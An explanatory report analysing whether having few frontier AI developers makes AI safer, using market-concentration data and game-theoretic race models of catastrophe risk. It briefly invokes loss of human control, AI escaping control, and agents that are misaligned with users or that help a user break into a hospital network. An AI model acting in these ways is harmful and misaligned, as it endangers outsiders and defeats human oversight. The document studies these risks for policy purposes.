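# Whether a concentrated frontier AI market helps or hurts safety

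## How concentrated is frontier AI, and what would concentration change?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. In late 2026 the usual list is five American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, which merged with the rocket company SpaceX earlier in the year. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether having so few developers is good for safety. Some think that governments can watch a handful of companies, and that a handful can agree to slow down, where fifty could not. Others think that a handful of companies with nobody to check them is itself the danger. The two camps often mean different things by "concentration".

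The list is short mostly because training is expensive. It is also a fixed cost, which a developer pays before it has any customers and which stays the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a billion. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, as Goldstein and Salib report in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), and outside guesses for its successor, GPT-5, run to about $1 billion. The wider build-out of data centres costs far more. The five largest US technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (June 2026). Money is not quite enough, because proprietary training data and researchers who know how to do this work are also scarce, according to *Neural Network Effects*, an article by the economist Anton Korinek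 for the Institute for New Economic Thinking about his research with Jai Vipra.

### Measuring concentration

A market is more concentrated when it has fewer firms or when a few firms hold larger shares. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms. It ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 (100²) for a monopoly. If five firms hold 20% each, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, one firm holds 40% and three hold 20% each, so the index rises to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. Any merger of two firms raises the index by twice the product of their shares, which in this example is 2 × 20 × 20 = 800.

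Because the index squares each firm's market share, it also rises when shares are more unequal. Five firms with equal shares give an index of 2,000, which doubles to 4,000 if one firm has 60% and the others have 10% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of a market depends on what the market shares measure. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies by Enterprise Technology Research, in which open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) accounted for more than a third of AI use. The survey counted use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Those tokens are cheap, so open-weight models presumably have a much smaller share of revenue, and none of the most capable systems is open-weight. The OECD also notes that market-share data are hard to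 find. For frontier AI, the HHI is more useful for thinking about a merger than for measuring the market.

Calling frontier AI concentrated can mean that few firms build frontier models, that one or two of them have most of the business, that the leader is far ahead of the next firm, or that all of them depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing. A market can easily be concentrated in one of these senses and not in another. If twenty developers have equal sales, the HHI, which is calculated from market shares, is only 500. But if one of the twenty has a model a year ahead of the rest and keeps it for its own use, that company alone decides how fast the frontier moves. If two developers split the market evenly and overtake each other every month, the HHI is 5,000, but neither can slow down without falling behind. The lone leader has time for safety work but nobody to hold it to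 doing any, whereas the two rivals can hold each other to it but have no time.

The real market has pulled these meanings apart too. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, so on a simple count of firms the market has opened up. Those firms build on much narrower foundations: in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most models, and three companies had 74% of the world cloud market. Revenue has stayed lopsided while the order flipped. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to figures from The Economist in Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*. For 2026 Goldman Sachs forecasts $53 billion for Anthropic, against an expected $35 billion for OpenAI. (Goldman led Anthropic's share sale, and Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners as revenue while OpenAI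 leaves out the partners' cut, so the true gap is probably smaller.)

### The frontier in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which company leads depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis combines several capability tests into one index, on which Google had 59 points, Anthropic 58, OpenAI 57 and Meta 50 when Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. On Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google had three of the top four places and Meta had the other, while the same Claude model came seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). In *Evaluating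 Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own set of 206 professional tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first. Arena votes measure what users like, so they are weak evidence about capability. Still, three different companies led on three respectable measures in one month, so no company had a runaway lead that the public could see.

The longer record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models have led since, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. This turnover is weaker evidence of fierce competition than people often take it to be, because Epoch counts models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor at the top, OpenAI's o1, led for another 98, so the company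 led for at least 194 days. In 2025 its o3-pro and GPT-5 led back to back for 119 days. Epoch also counts any improvement as a change of leader, including some within the margin of error. No company has since led for as long as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but the lead passes between companies much more slowly than between models.

Open-weight models trail the best models by several months. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six on a stricter test that requires the open-weight model to have the higher score outright. The score gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may be larger, according to Epoch, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public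 ones and the leading companies do not release everything they have. For hacking skills, which matter more to safety than an average over benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch AI's comparison, Chinese models in general have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

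The OECD calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, but also says that leading firms face heavy pressure from better models. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers offering the best quality at some price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and developers stay in that group for only a few months. The OECD is more pessimistic about the future, because control of chips, cloud computing and data could favour companies that own several layers of the AI supply chain.

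Some of those companies also own parts of their rivals. Google holds about 13.7% of Anthropic and Amazon about 14.7%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*. The HHI treats Google and Anthropic as wholly separate firms, even though Google, as a shareholder, gains when Anthropic gains.

The number of companies at the frontier depends on the measure. Based on revenue and valuations, Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes "a two-horse race" between Anthropic and OpenAI. Capability tests add at least Google. A looser cut-off also includes Meta and xAI, and the OECD's measure of quality for the price gives eight companies. For most safety questions, the relevant number is how many companies can train a model more capable than any before it, probably three to five.

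### Too concentrated already, or contested?

Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4 as of October 2024. Prices were so low that some observers thought the leading laboratories were barely covering the cost of running their models. But Korinek and Vipra worried that the market would tip towards monopoly. Rising training costs and low running costs favour the company with the most customers. Good models attract users, whose data make the models better, and users get used to one system and stay. A company with the best AI can also use it to build the next one faster, which INET calls an "intelligence feedback loop".

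According to Goldstein and Salib, the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman go further, arguing that the industry is already too concentrated and has the features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two can. They want the government to act now, with measures that could include price regulation or a public competitor, because an established monopolist would fight regulation harder.

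Newer work also raises concerns about concentration. Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (2026) that users can easily switch chatbots, but not a personal agent that knows their habits and has access to their bank and calendar. Wheeler, in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), expects that a crash could let the dominant firms absorb the weaker ones, as happened with the railroads. Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are already investigating parts of the industry, as Bologa notes in *AI Antitrust* (2026).

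Goldstein and Salib answer that being second costs far less than leading. Capability rises with computing power only as a power law, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computation. If, for illustration, performance grew as the tenth root of computing power, doubling performance would take about a thousand times (2¹⁰) as much computing power, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still reach 79% of the leader's performance. Better methods also halve the cost of reaching a given level about every eight months, so a $1 billion training run should cost about $125 million two years later. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model to a level well beyond GPT-4. They concede that this figure leaves out the research behind the run. They also doubt that user data still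 matter much, since developers now improve models largely by letting them practise on problems with checkable answers. And a $1 billion training run is not prohibitively expensive in a market where one company already takes in more than $10 billion a year.

Others reach the same conclusion with less argument. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said at an antitrust event in March 2026 that the country was blessed with "at least five frontier AI labs" (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), finds that lasting market power and demonstrable harm to competition "remain elusive". *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Jones, 2026) reports falling prices and repeated changes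 in which companies lead, though the study comes from a trade association of technology companies.

The evidence on current prices and product quality favours the second camp, but it is less informative about safety. A follower six months behind can limit what OpenAI charges for abilities its models had last spring, but it does not control whether OpenAI trains the next model, or how carefully. Antitrust lawyers are therefore right to count DeepSeek as a competitor for many customers, although someone worried about a dangerous new capability is right to leave it out for the first six months. The followers are not catching up, either. Epoch's earlier estimate of the open-weight lag, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months, and its newer estimate is four. The record of leads also shows no sign of the tipping that Korinek and Vipra feared, at least through mid-2026. If their intelligence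 feedback loop takes hold, the first sign would probably be one company's lead that keeps growing.

### The harms at stake, and the two views

"Safety" here covers three kinds of harm. The first is accident, in which an AI system does damage that nobody intended. In the extreme case, people lose control of the system and cannot stop it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system may escape human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The second is misuse by outsiders, such as criminals or hostile states. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers, and that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. The third is abuse by developers or those who command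 them, including governments. Von Thun's examples are manipulation of consumers and surveillance through personal agents. Much of this damage is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the decision-maker. A change in the market that reduces one of these harms may increase another.

On one view, AI is safer with fewer developers. A company races when it develops faster, or with less safety work, than it would if no rival could overtake it, and having fewer rivals eases that pressure. Five chief executives, unlike fifty, can also agree on pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can catch up, and can check that the others comply. A regulator can place inspectors in all five companies. Each company can afford serious protection against theft, and thieves have fewer targets. If a pause becomes necessary, few people have to agree to it. People who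 hold this view are wary of breaking up big developers. They also tend to oppose releasing the weights of the most capable models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Some favour a single project, one merged or state-backed effort that does all frontier development in a country or bloc.

Opponents of concentration argue that AI is more dangerous when fewer companies develop it. A company behaves better when customers, staff, insurers or investors can leave for a rival, but this pressure, known as competitive discipline, weakens when there are few rivals. A few rich companies can also bring about regulatory capture, where a regulator serves the companies it supervises instead of the public. In an article reprinted by Ya Libnan, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, made that charge against Anthropic's proposal for mandatory audits and pauses,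 because he thinks only the big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs. If most of the world relies on three or four models, one shared mistake can make many systems fail at once, which is called correlated failure. Whoever controls the few companies that build the most capable systems may also end up with more power than any government or court can check. People who hold this view want strict enforcement of antitrust law, which targets agreements, mergers and conduct that harm competition, and they often welcome open-weight models as an alternative to relying on the biggest companies.

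## Do more developers make the race more dangerous?

A developer that delays a model's release for extra tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This explains why companies race, but it does not show that adding developers makes them race harder, since two companies with almost equal models might race as hard as fifty.

Settling this question requires a formal model that specifies what each developer chooses and what it stands to gain. Three models address the question directly, and in all three an extra developer usually makes a catastrophe more likely. The models don't give the true probability of a catastrophe, but they show why an extra developer matters and when it does not.

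### Cutting corners to finish first

The oldest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that became a journal article in 2016.

Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses its level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

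The maximum μ measures how much skill counts. Skipping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that rarely changes who wins, but if μ is 0.1, it almost always does.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

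Suppose no team knows its own capability or any rival's. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team was going to win anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, and each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. Adding teams shrinks the expected loss but not the expected gain, so each team has less reason to be careful.

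If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks than stronger ones, whose capability lets them be careful.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead over the second-best team, Δ. To overtake a leader with precautions s, the runner-up would have to cut its own precautions to just under s − Δ. That would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, whereas staying behind gives it s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. The leader therefore takes precautions only up to Δ/e, because beyond that the runner-up would gain by cutting its own to overtake. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the top two of many random capability draws tend to be closer together.

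With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race here is never less safe when teams know no one's capabilities, not even their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Which of the other two settings is safer depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters.

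Armstrong and colleagues also found an exception, in which more teams make the race less dangerous. When teams know only their own capabilities, a disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. If skill counts for enough, this benefit outweighs the extra pressure from having more competitors. But the exception is narrow. By their formulas, with enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk only if μ is above about 3.8, and at that level the risk with two teams is already only about 5%.

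The case where everyone knows everyone's capability is probably closest to today's industry, where companies publish test scores and outsiders rank them. In that case, for a given lead Δ, the number of teams does not affect the risk. Ten teams with a clear leader are safer than two that are tied. A merger between the two best teams would usually help, because the next team is further behind. A merger between the fourth and fifth would have no effect unless the combined team caught up with the leader, which would increase the danger. The paper's advice to encourage groups to merge does not distinguish between these cases.

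### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

That model leaves out money and chips, which are central to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In this paper, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which delays AGI but lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom".

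In the newer model, dividing the same total resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does. Extra money cannot explain this, since the industry's total resources have not changed. The likely reason is close to the one in the older model. A firm with many rivals will probably not be the one that builds AGI, so its spending on safety will probably protect nobody.

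The fixed pool also makes this model the most relevant of the three to mergers and break-ups, which rearrange existing chips and researchers. It fits less well when a new entrant brings new money, because that adds to the pool.

The paper's most striking result is that above a critical market size, even the firm that wins the race can expect to lose from AGI, yet firms still race. In smaller markets, the winner can expect to gain.

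Suppose, using invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and that doom costs every firm 150, whoever caused it. If there are few firms and the risk of doom is 20%, the winner can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50. If there are more firms and the risk is 50%, the winner can expect 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25. Every firm would then be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that loses the race can expect −75, because it bears the same risk of doom without a chance at the prize. Winning is still better than losing by 50, so nobody drops out. The winner breaks even at a risk of 40%, and the critical market size is the number of firms at which competition pushes the risk that high.

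Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that this gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that applies to everyone eases the pressure on each firm to keep up.

This fits what some chief executives say. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Their statements do not show that the industry is past the critical size, because an executive who expects AGI to be hugely profitable, but more so if it came a few years later, would say the same.

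Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar conclusion with a model of when to invest. In the model, the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and Tan calculates how much private liability is needed to make waiting worthwhile again.

Extra resources always bring AGI closer. They also lower the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because the firms spend some of the resources on safety, but they raise it when there are more. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated market. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain, contrary to ordinary competition policy.

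### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) works out how much difference it would make to have two developers instead of three, or three instead of four, in one detailed scenario. The scenario covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

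Each developer, or lab, chooses a fixed share, x, of its computing power to put into capability research. Another 5% goes into safety research, and customers get the rest. A lab with a higher x reaches the end of the period sooner. But safety knowledge takes time to build up, so that lab also reaches each dangerous level of capability knowing less about how to control it.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them.

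If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a commercial prize, Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize over a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how decisive a head start is. At κ = 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Labs also discount the future at rate r per month, so they would want to arrive early even without rivals.

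Suppose N identical labs are going at the same speed, and one considers speeding up enough to arrive a month sooner. Let V be the cumulative hazard the industry would add if every lab did this. Gan calls V the value of a month, because it is also the hazard the industry would avoid by taking a month longer.

A lab that speeds up alone adds only V/N to the risk, because it accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard. Its expected loss is therefore V/N of everything it stands to gain.

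The lab gains r from getting its money a month earlier. It also gains a better chance at the prize, because a month's head start raises that chance from 1/N by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this increase by the prize, Π, and dividing by the lab's expected stake, Π/N + B, gives κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything at stake in the industry, Π/(Π + NB).

The labs stop speeding up when cost and benefit are equal:

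V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

**V = Nr + κ(N−1)π**

A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month would cut the industry's hazard by at least the right-hand side, which is the hurdle. If a single rule set the pace for all labs, the hurdle would be just r, because the labs would count the whole hazard and delay wouldn't change any lab's chance at the prize.

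Two forces raise the hurdle above r. The first is a hazard externality, in which each lab ignores the part of its danger that falls on the others. This raises the hurdle from r to Nr. The second is the contest for the prize, which adds κ(N−1)π. The contest is pure waste for the industry as a whole, since some lab wins the prize at any speed.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times B, so π = 3/(3+N). For three labs, π is 0.5 and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The same calculation gives the hurdles for two and four labs. The last three columns of the table come from Gan's simulation.

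| Labs | Nr | κ(N−1)π | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint profits, takeoff would last 69 months and the probability would be 6%.

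These figures are scenario inputs and their consequences, not estimates of real danger. Nearly everything in the row for three labs is an input. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that three racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, and chooses the value of κ that produces this result. The model itself supplies the differences between that row and the other two.

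Even there, the row for four labs is somewhat suspect, because the labs put 95% of their computing power into research and 5% into safety, leaving none to serve customers. No real company could afford that, but the model allows it because the payoffs exclude revenue during takeoff. Four labs are also already going as fast as they can, so adding a fifth leaves the probability at 81%. Gan's figures are therefore a reason to care whether there are two labs or three, but they don't show whether fifteen would be worse than five.

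The two forces also compound each other. With three labs, removing only the contest cuts the probability from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each lab count all the hazard from its own research cuts it to 33%. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, 39% if second, and 65% on average across the two orders.

If the contest matters that much, reducing the number of labs is only one way to calm the race. Halving κ with three labs brings the probability down to 49%, slightly better than the 53% that comes from losing a lab. A low κ describes a market in which arriving first settles little, for example because customers can easily move to a later model. Measures that make switching easier usually count as pro-competition policy, and in this model they slow the race. (So would publishing every capability finding at once, since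 nobody could then get ahead.)

### Changing the inputs

Gan's main comparison holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given speed. Going from three labs to four therefore gives each lab a smaller share of the same hazard, and the new lab raises the total only by changing incentives. One could object that a fourth lab adds another place where something can go wrong.

Gan therefore also runs a version in which each lab's hazard stays the same as others join. With three labs as the reference, the condition becomes V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π. It gives hurdles of about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each has slightly less reason to hurry, because the prize is a shrinking part of what is at stake and a newcomer no longer dilutes each lab's responsibility. Total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, because there are more labs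 that could go wrong. This result comes from the simulation, and other inputs could overturn it.

Extra labs are dangerous in both versions, but for different reasons. In the main version, they make everyone hurry. In this one, beyond three labs, they add danger because there are more of them. A rule that limited every lab's speed would deal with most of the first problem and less of the second.

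Fudenberg and Koh make the opposite assumption about extra labs. In their model, the danger depends only on how far the leader has gone, as if disaster strikes when the technology crosses some unknown line. A follower that repeats what the leader has survived adds no danger. Each of two firms decides when to stop for good, and each sees at once when the other stops. Going further raises a firm's profits by some percentage but also raises the risk of losing everything. The firms stop no earlier than a monopolist would, and no later than the point at which that risk would outweigh the gain for a firm whose rival had already stopped, because past that point whoever stops first can be sure that the other will follow.

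The upper limit holds for any number of firms, by the same reasoning, so adding firms does not by itself produce an endless race, though it may change the limit. Suppose the firms share a fixed prize by the same kind of contest as in Gan's model. The percentage gain from pulling ahead of n − 1 level rivals is then κ(1 − 1/n) per month. This is zero for a firm without rivals, κ/2 with two firms, 2κ/3 with three and 4κ/5 with five. The second firm raises the gain more than all later ones together. In this model, a merger that reduces five firms to four lowers the gain only slightly, from 4κ/5 to 3κ/4.

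This result is about a different kind of information from the one in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, which may be why it seems to clash with their finding that information makes races more dangerous. In their model, developers can learn that a rival is close behind, which gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh model news that a rival has stopped, which makes it safe for others to stop too. If that news arrives slowly enough, they find equilibria in which nobody ever stops and disaster is certain.

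How much risk racing adds also depends on how dangerous full speed is. Gan repeats the exercise for three labs with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. The hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. Racing then adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The contest explains less of this gap, an average of 44%, and the hazard externality explains the rest.

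In this milder case, a weak contest, with κ at about 0.01, is enough to make three labs race at half of their computing power. Gan does not report probabilities for two and four labs, but at that κ the formula puts the hurdles at roughly 1.1% for two labs, 1.7% for three and 2.3% for four. The hurdle still rises with the number of labs, but there is much less risk for a merger to remove.

The scenario breaks down if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because impatience and the externality alone would then push three labs to use more than half of their computing power, even with no contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give lower median probabilities, of 5% to 10%. Those surveys do not assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than their figures suggest, but the table above is of little use to someone who believes those figures. The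 scenario fails in a similar way if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

The answer also depends on whether a month of delay improves safety. In Gan's model it does, because safety research continues while capability research slows down. If safety research achieved nothing, V would be negative, because a slower takeoff would only mean more months spent with dangerous systems. Labs would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The two sides of the debate about concentration seldom argue about this, but it matters more than the number of companies, because a slower race with fewer developers helps only if somebody uses the extra time to improve safety.

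### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

Gan's comparison assumes equal labs, but some real developers are ahead of others, and a lead can change behaviour more than a change in the number of developers does. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a team with a large enough lead takes full precautions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, is less reassuring. It models two firms and a level of safe capability that rises over time. When one firm is ahead, its best plan can be to race on until a certain date and then pause until the other catches up. The lead then results in a pause, but only after the leader has used it to go faster. The follower goes at full speed throughout.

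No company had a clear lead in late 2026, so it is fair to describe the top three labs as equal, but not all five.

None of the three models has customers who care about safety. A developer that cuts corners gets ahead and is worse off only if there is a catastrophe. The models therefore leave out the pressure such customers would put on developers to be safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this pressure among several firms that build products on one provider's AI. Competition makes these firms invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits, but it also lowers their profits, and so their means to invest. These firms are not racing to be first, so the result does not refute the race models. But it shows that whether competition helps or hurts safety depends on what customers can see and reward. Customers can see when a chatbot leaks their data,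 but they are much less likely to see that a lab has done too little to prevent a loss of control, which is the danger in the race models.

Gan also counts only domestic labs, leaving out foreign rivals. If a Chinese lab were as capable as the three American ones, merging two of the American labs would take the model from four labs to three. The probability would then fall from 81% to 75%, rather than from 75% to 53% as it does when three labs become two. Chinese labs actually lag by about seven months, but with κ at 0.075, a lab seven months behind two tied leaders still wins the prize 23% of the time.

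A country that merged its labs to slow down would also face the problem that slowing down achieves less when rivals don't do the same. In Gan's scenario, one lab that slows down by itself achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a study of rival states, fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating on an agreement, but a state that cheats to reach AGI first is deterred only if others can detect the cheating.

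The last assumption is that a merged company behaves like one lab. If the two former labs' teams keep separate models, and the board gives the next data centre to whichever team is ahead, part of the contest continues inside the company. It should be milder than a contest between companies, because the board bears the whole risk from both teams and can order both to slow down. But this depends on the board knowing what each team is doing and being willing to make the faster one wait.

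## Does competition reward the safer developer?

The race models leave out customers who would drop a careless developer for a safer one. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited such customers in arguing against an industry-wide slowdown. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. He added that any lab neglecting alignment "will fall behind", according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, and that companies can be liable for the harm they cause. He gave the example of Meta's Muse agent, which the company delayed for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to do the same.

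Economists have studied both of these incentives, lost customers and legal liability, for decades, and they know fairly well where each one fails.

### What a firm loses when customers leave

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the fear of losing customers is enough to make a firm keep its promises about quality. They assume that no court enforces those promises and that managers care only about money. They also assume that buyers cannot judge quality above a bare minimum before they buy, but that buyers tell each other everything they learn. A firm that cheats one customer therefore loses all its future sales of anything better than the minimum.

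A firm in a perfectly competitive market always cheats. Competition has pushed its price down to its costs, so it gives up no profit on the sales it would lose. A firm stays honest only if its price is far enough above cost that the future profits it would lose outweigh the gain from cheating once. If customers buy once a year and the interest rate is 5%, it stays honest only if a year of cheating would earn less than 21 times (1.05/0.05) the yearly profit from honesty.

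Customer pressure should improve safety most when there are a few profitable developers and customers can easily switch between them, which complicates the case for having many developers. Fifty developers in a price war would make little profit, so they would have little to lose by cutting corners on safety. A monopolist has plenty to lose, but its customers can leave only by giving up the product.

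Klein and Leffler argue that costs a firm cannot recover by selling its assets also help keep it honest, because it needs future sales to earn them back. The cost of training a frontier model is a good example, since a model that nobody trusts has little resale value. Chips are different because another company would rent them. So the expense that keeps the number of developers small also gives each of them a reason to protect its reputation.

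### Harms that customers cannot punish

Competition rewards the safer developer only if customers notice the harm, know which firm caused it, suffer it themselves, and see such failures often enough to compare firms. An agent deleting its user's files meets all four conditions, but the harms that worry safety researchers most tend to fail at least one.

Having fewer developers helps safety when customers blame the whole industry for one firm's failure. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales. This could happen in AI, since a bank's customers may not know whose model the bank uses, and a large enough accident could turn the public against AI in general. A careless developer would then bear about a third of the lost business in an industry of three equal firms, but only a fiftieth in an industry of fifty.

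The people harmed by an AI system are often not the developer's customers, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Zuckerberg's argument is about agents that do what their users ask, which would include an agent that helps its user break into a hospital's network. Some users may even prefer the developer whose model refuses less. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly argues that market forces add to the pressure from liability when a product harms its buyers, but provide too little discipline for catastrophes that harm outsiders.

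When disasters are rare, customers also learn very little about safety from developers' track records. Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless developer still has about a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the careful one, so customers could hardly tell them apart by their records. Smaller failures would be more informative if the developers that have them are also the ones likely to cause a catastrophe. Outside testing could help too, and Zuckerberg wants more independent evaluators, according to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026). But the evaluators' findings would influence customers only if customers cared about dangers to other people.

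### Accidents bigger than the company

Liability could fill some of these gaps, because people who aren't a firm's customers can still sue it. But a firm cannot pay more than it has, and lawyers call a defendant who can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person would lose no more money than if the accident caused $30,000 of harm.

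In Shavell's model, an injurer can spend x on care to lower the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident would cause harm H, the socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)H. A risk-neutral injurer who has only y to lose minimises x + p(x)y instead. When y is less than H, the injurer takes too little care, and when y is small enough, none at all.

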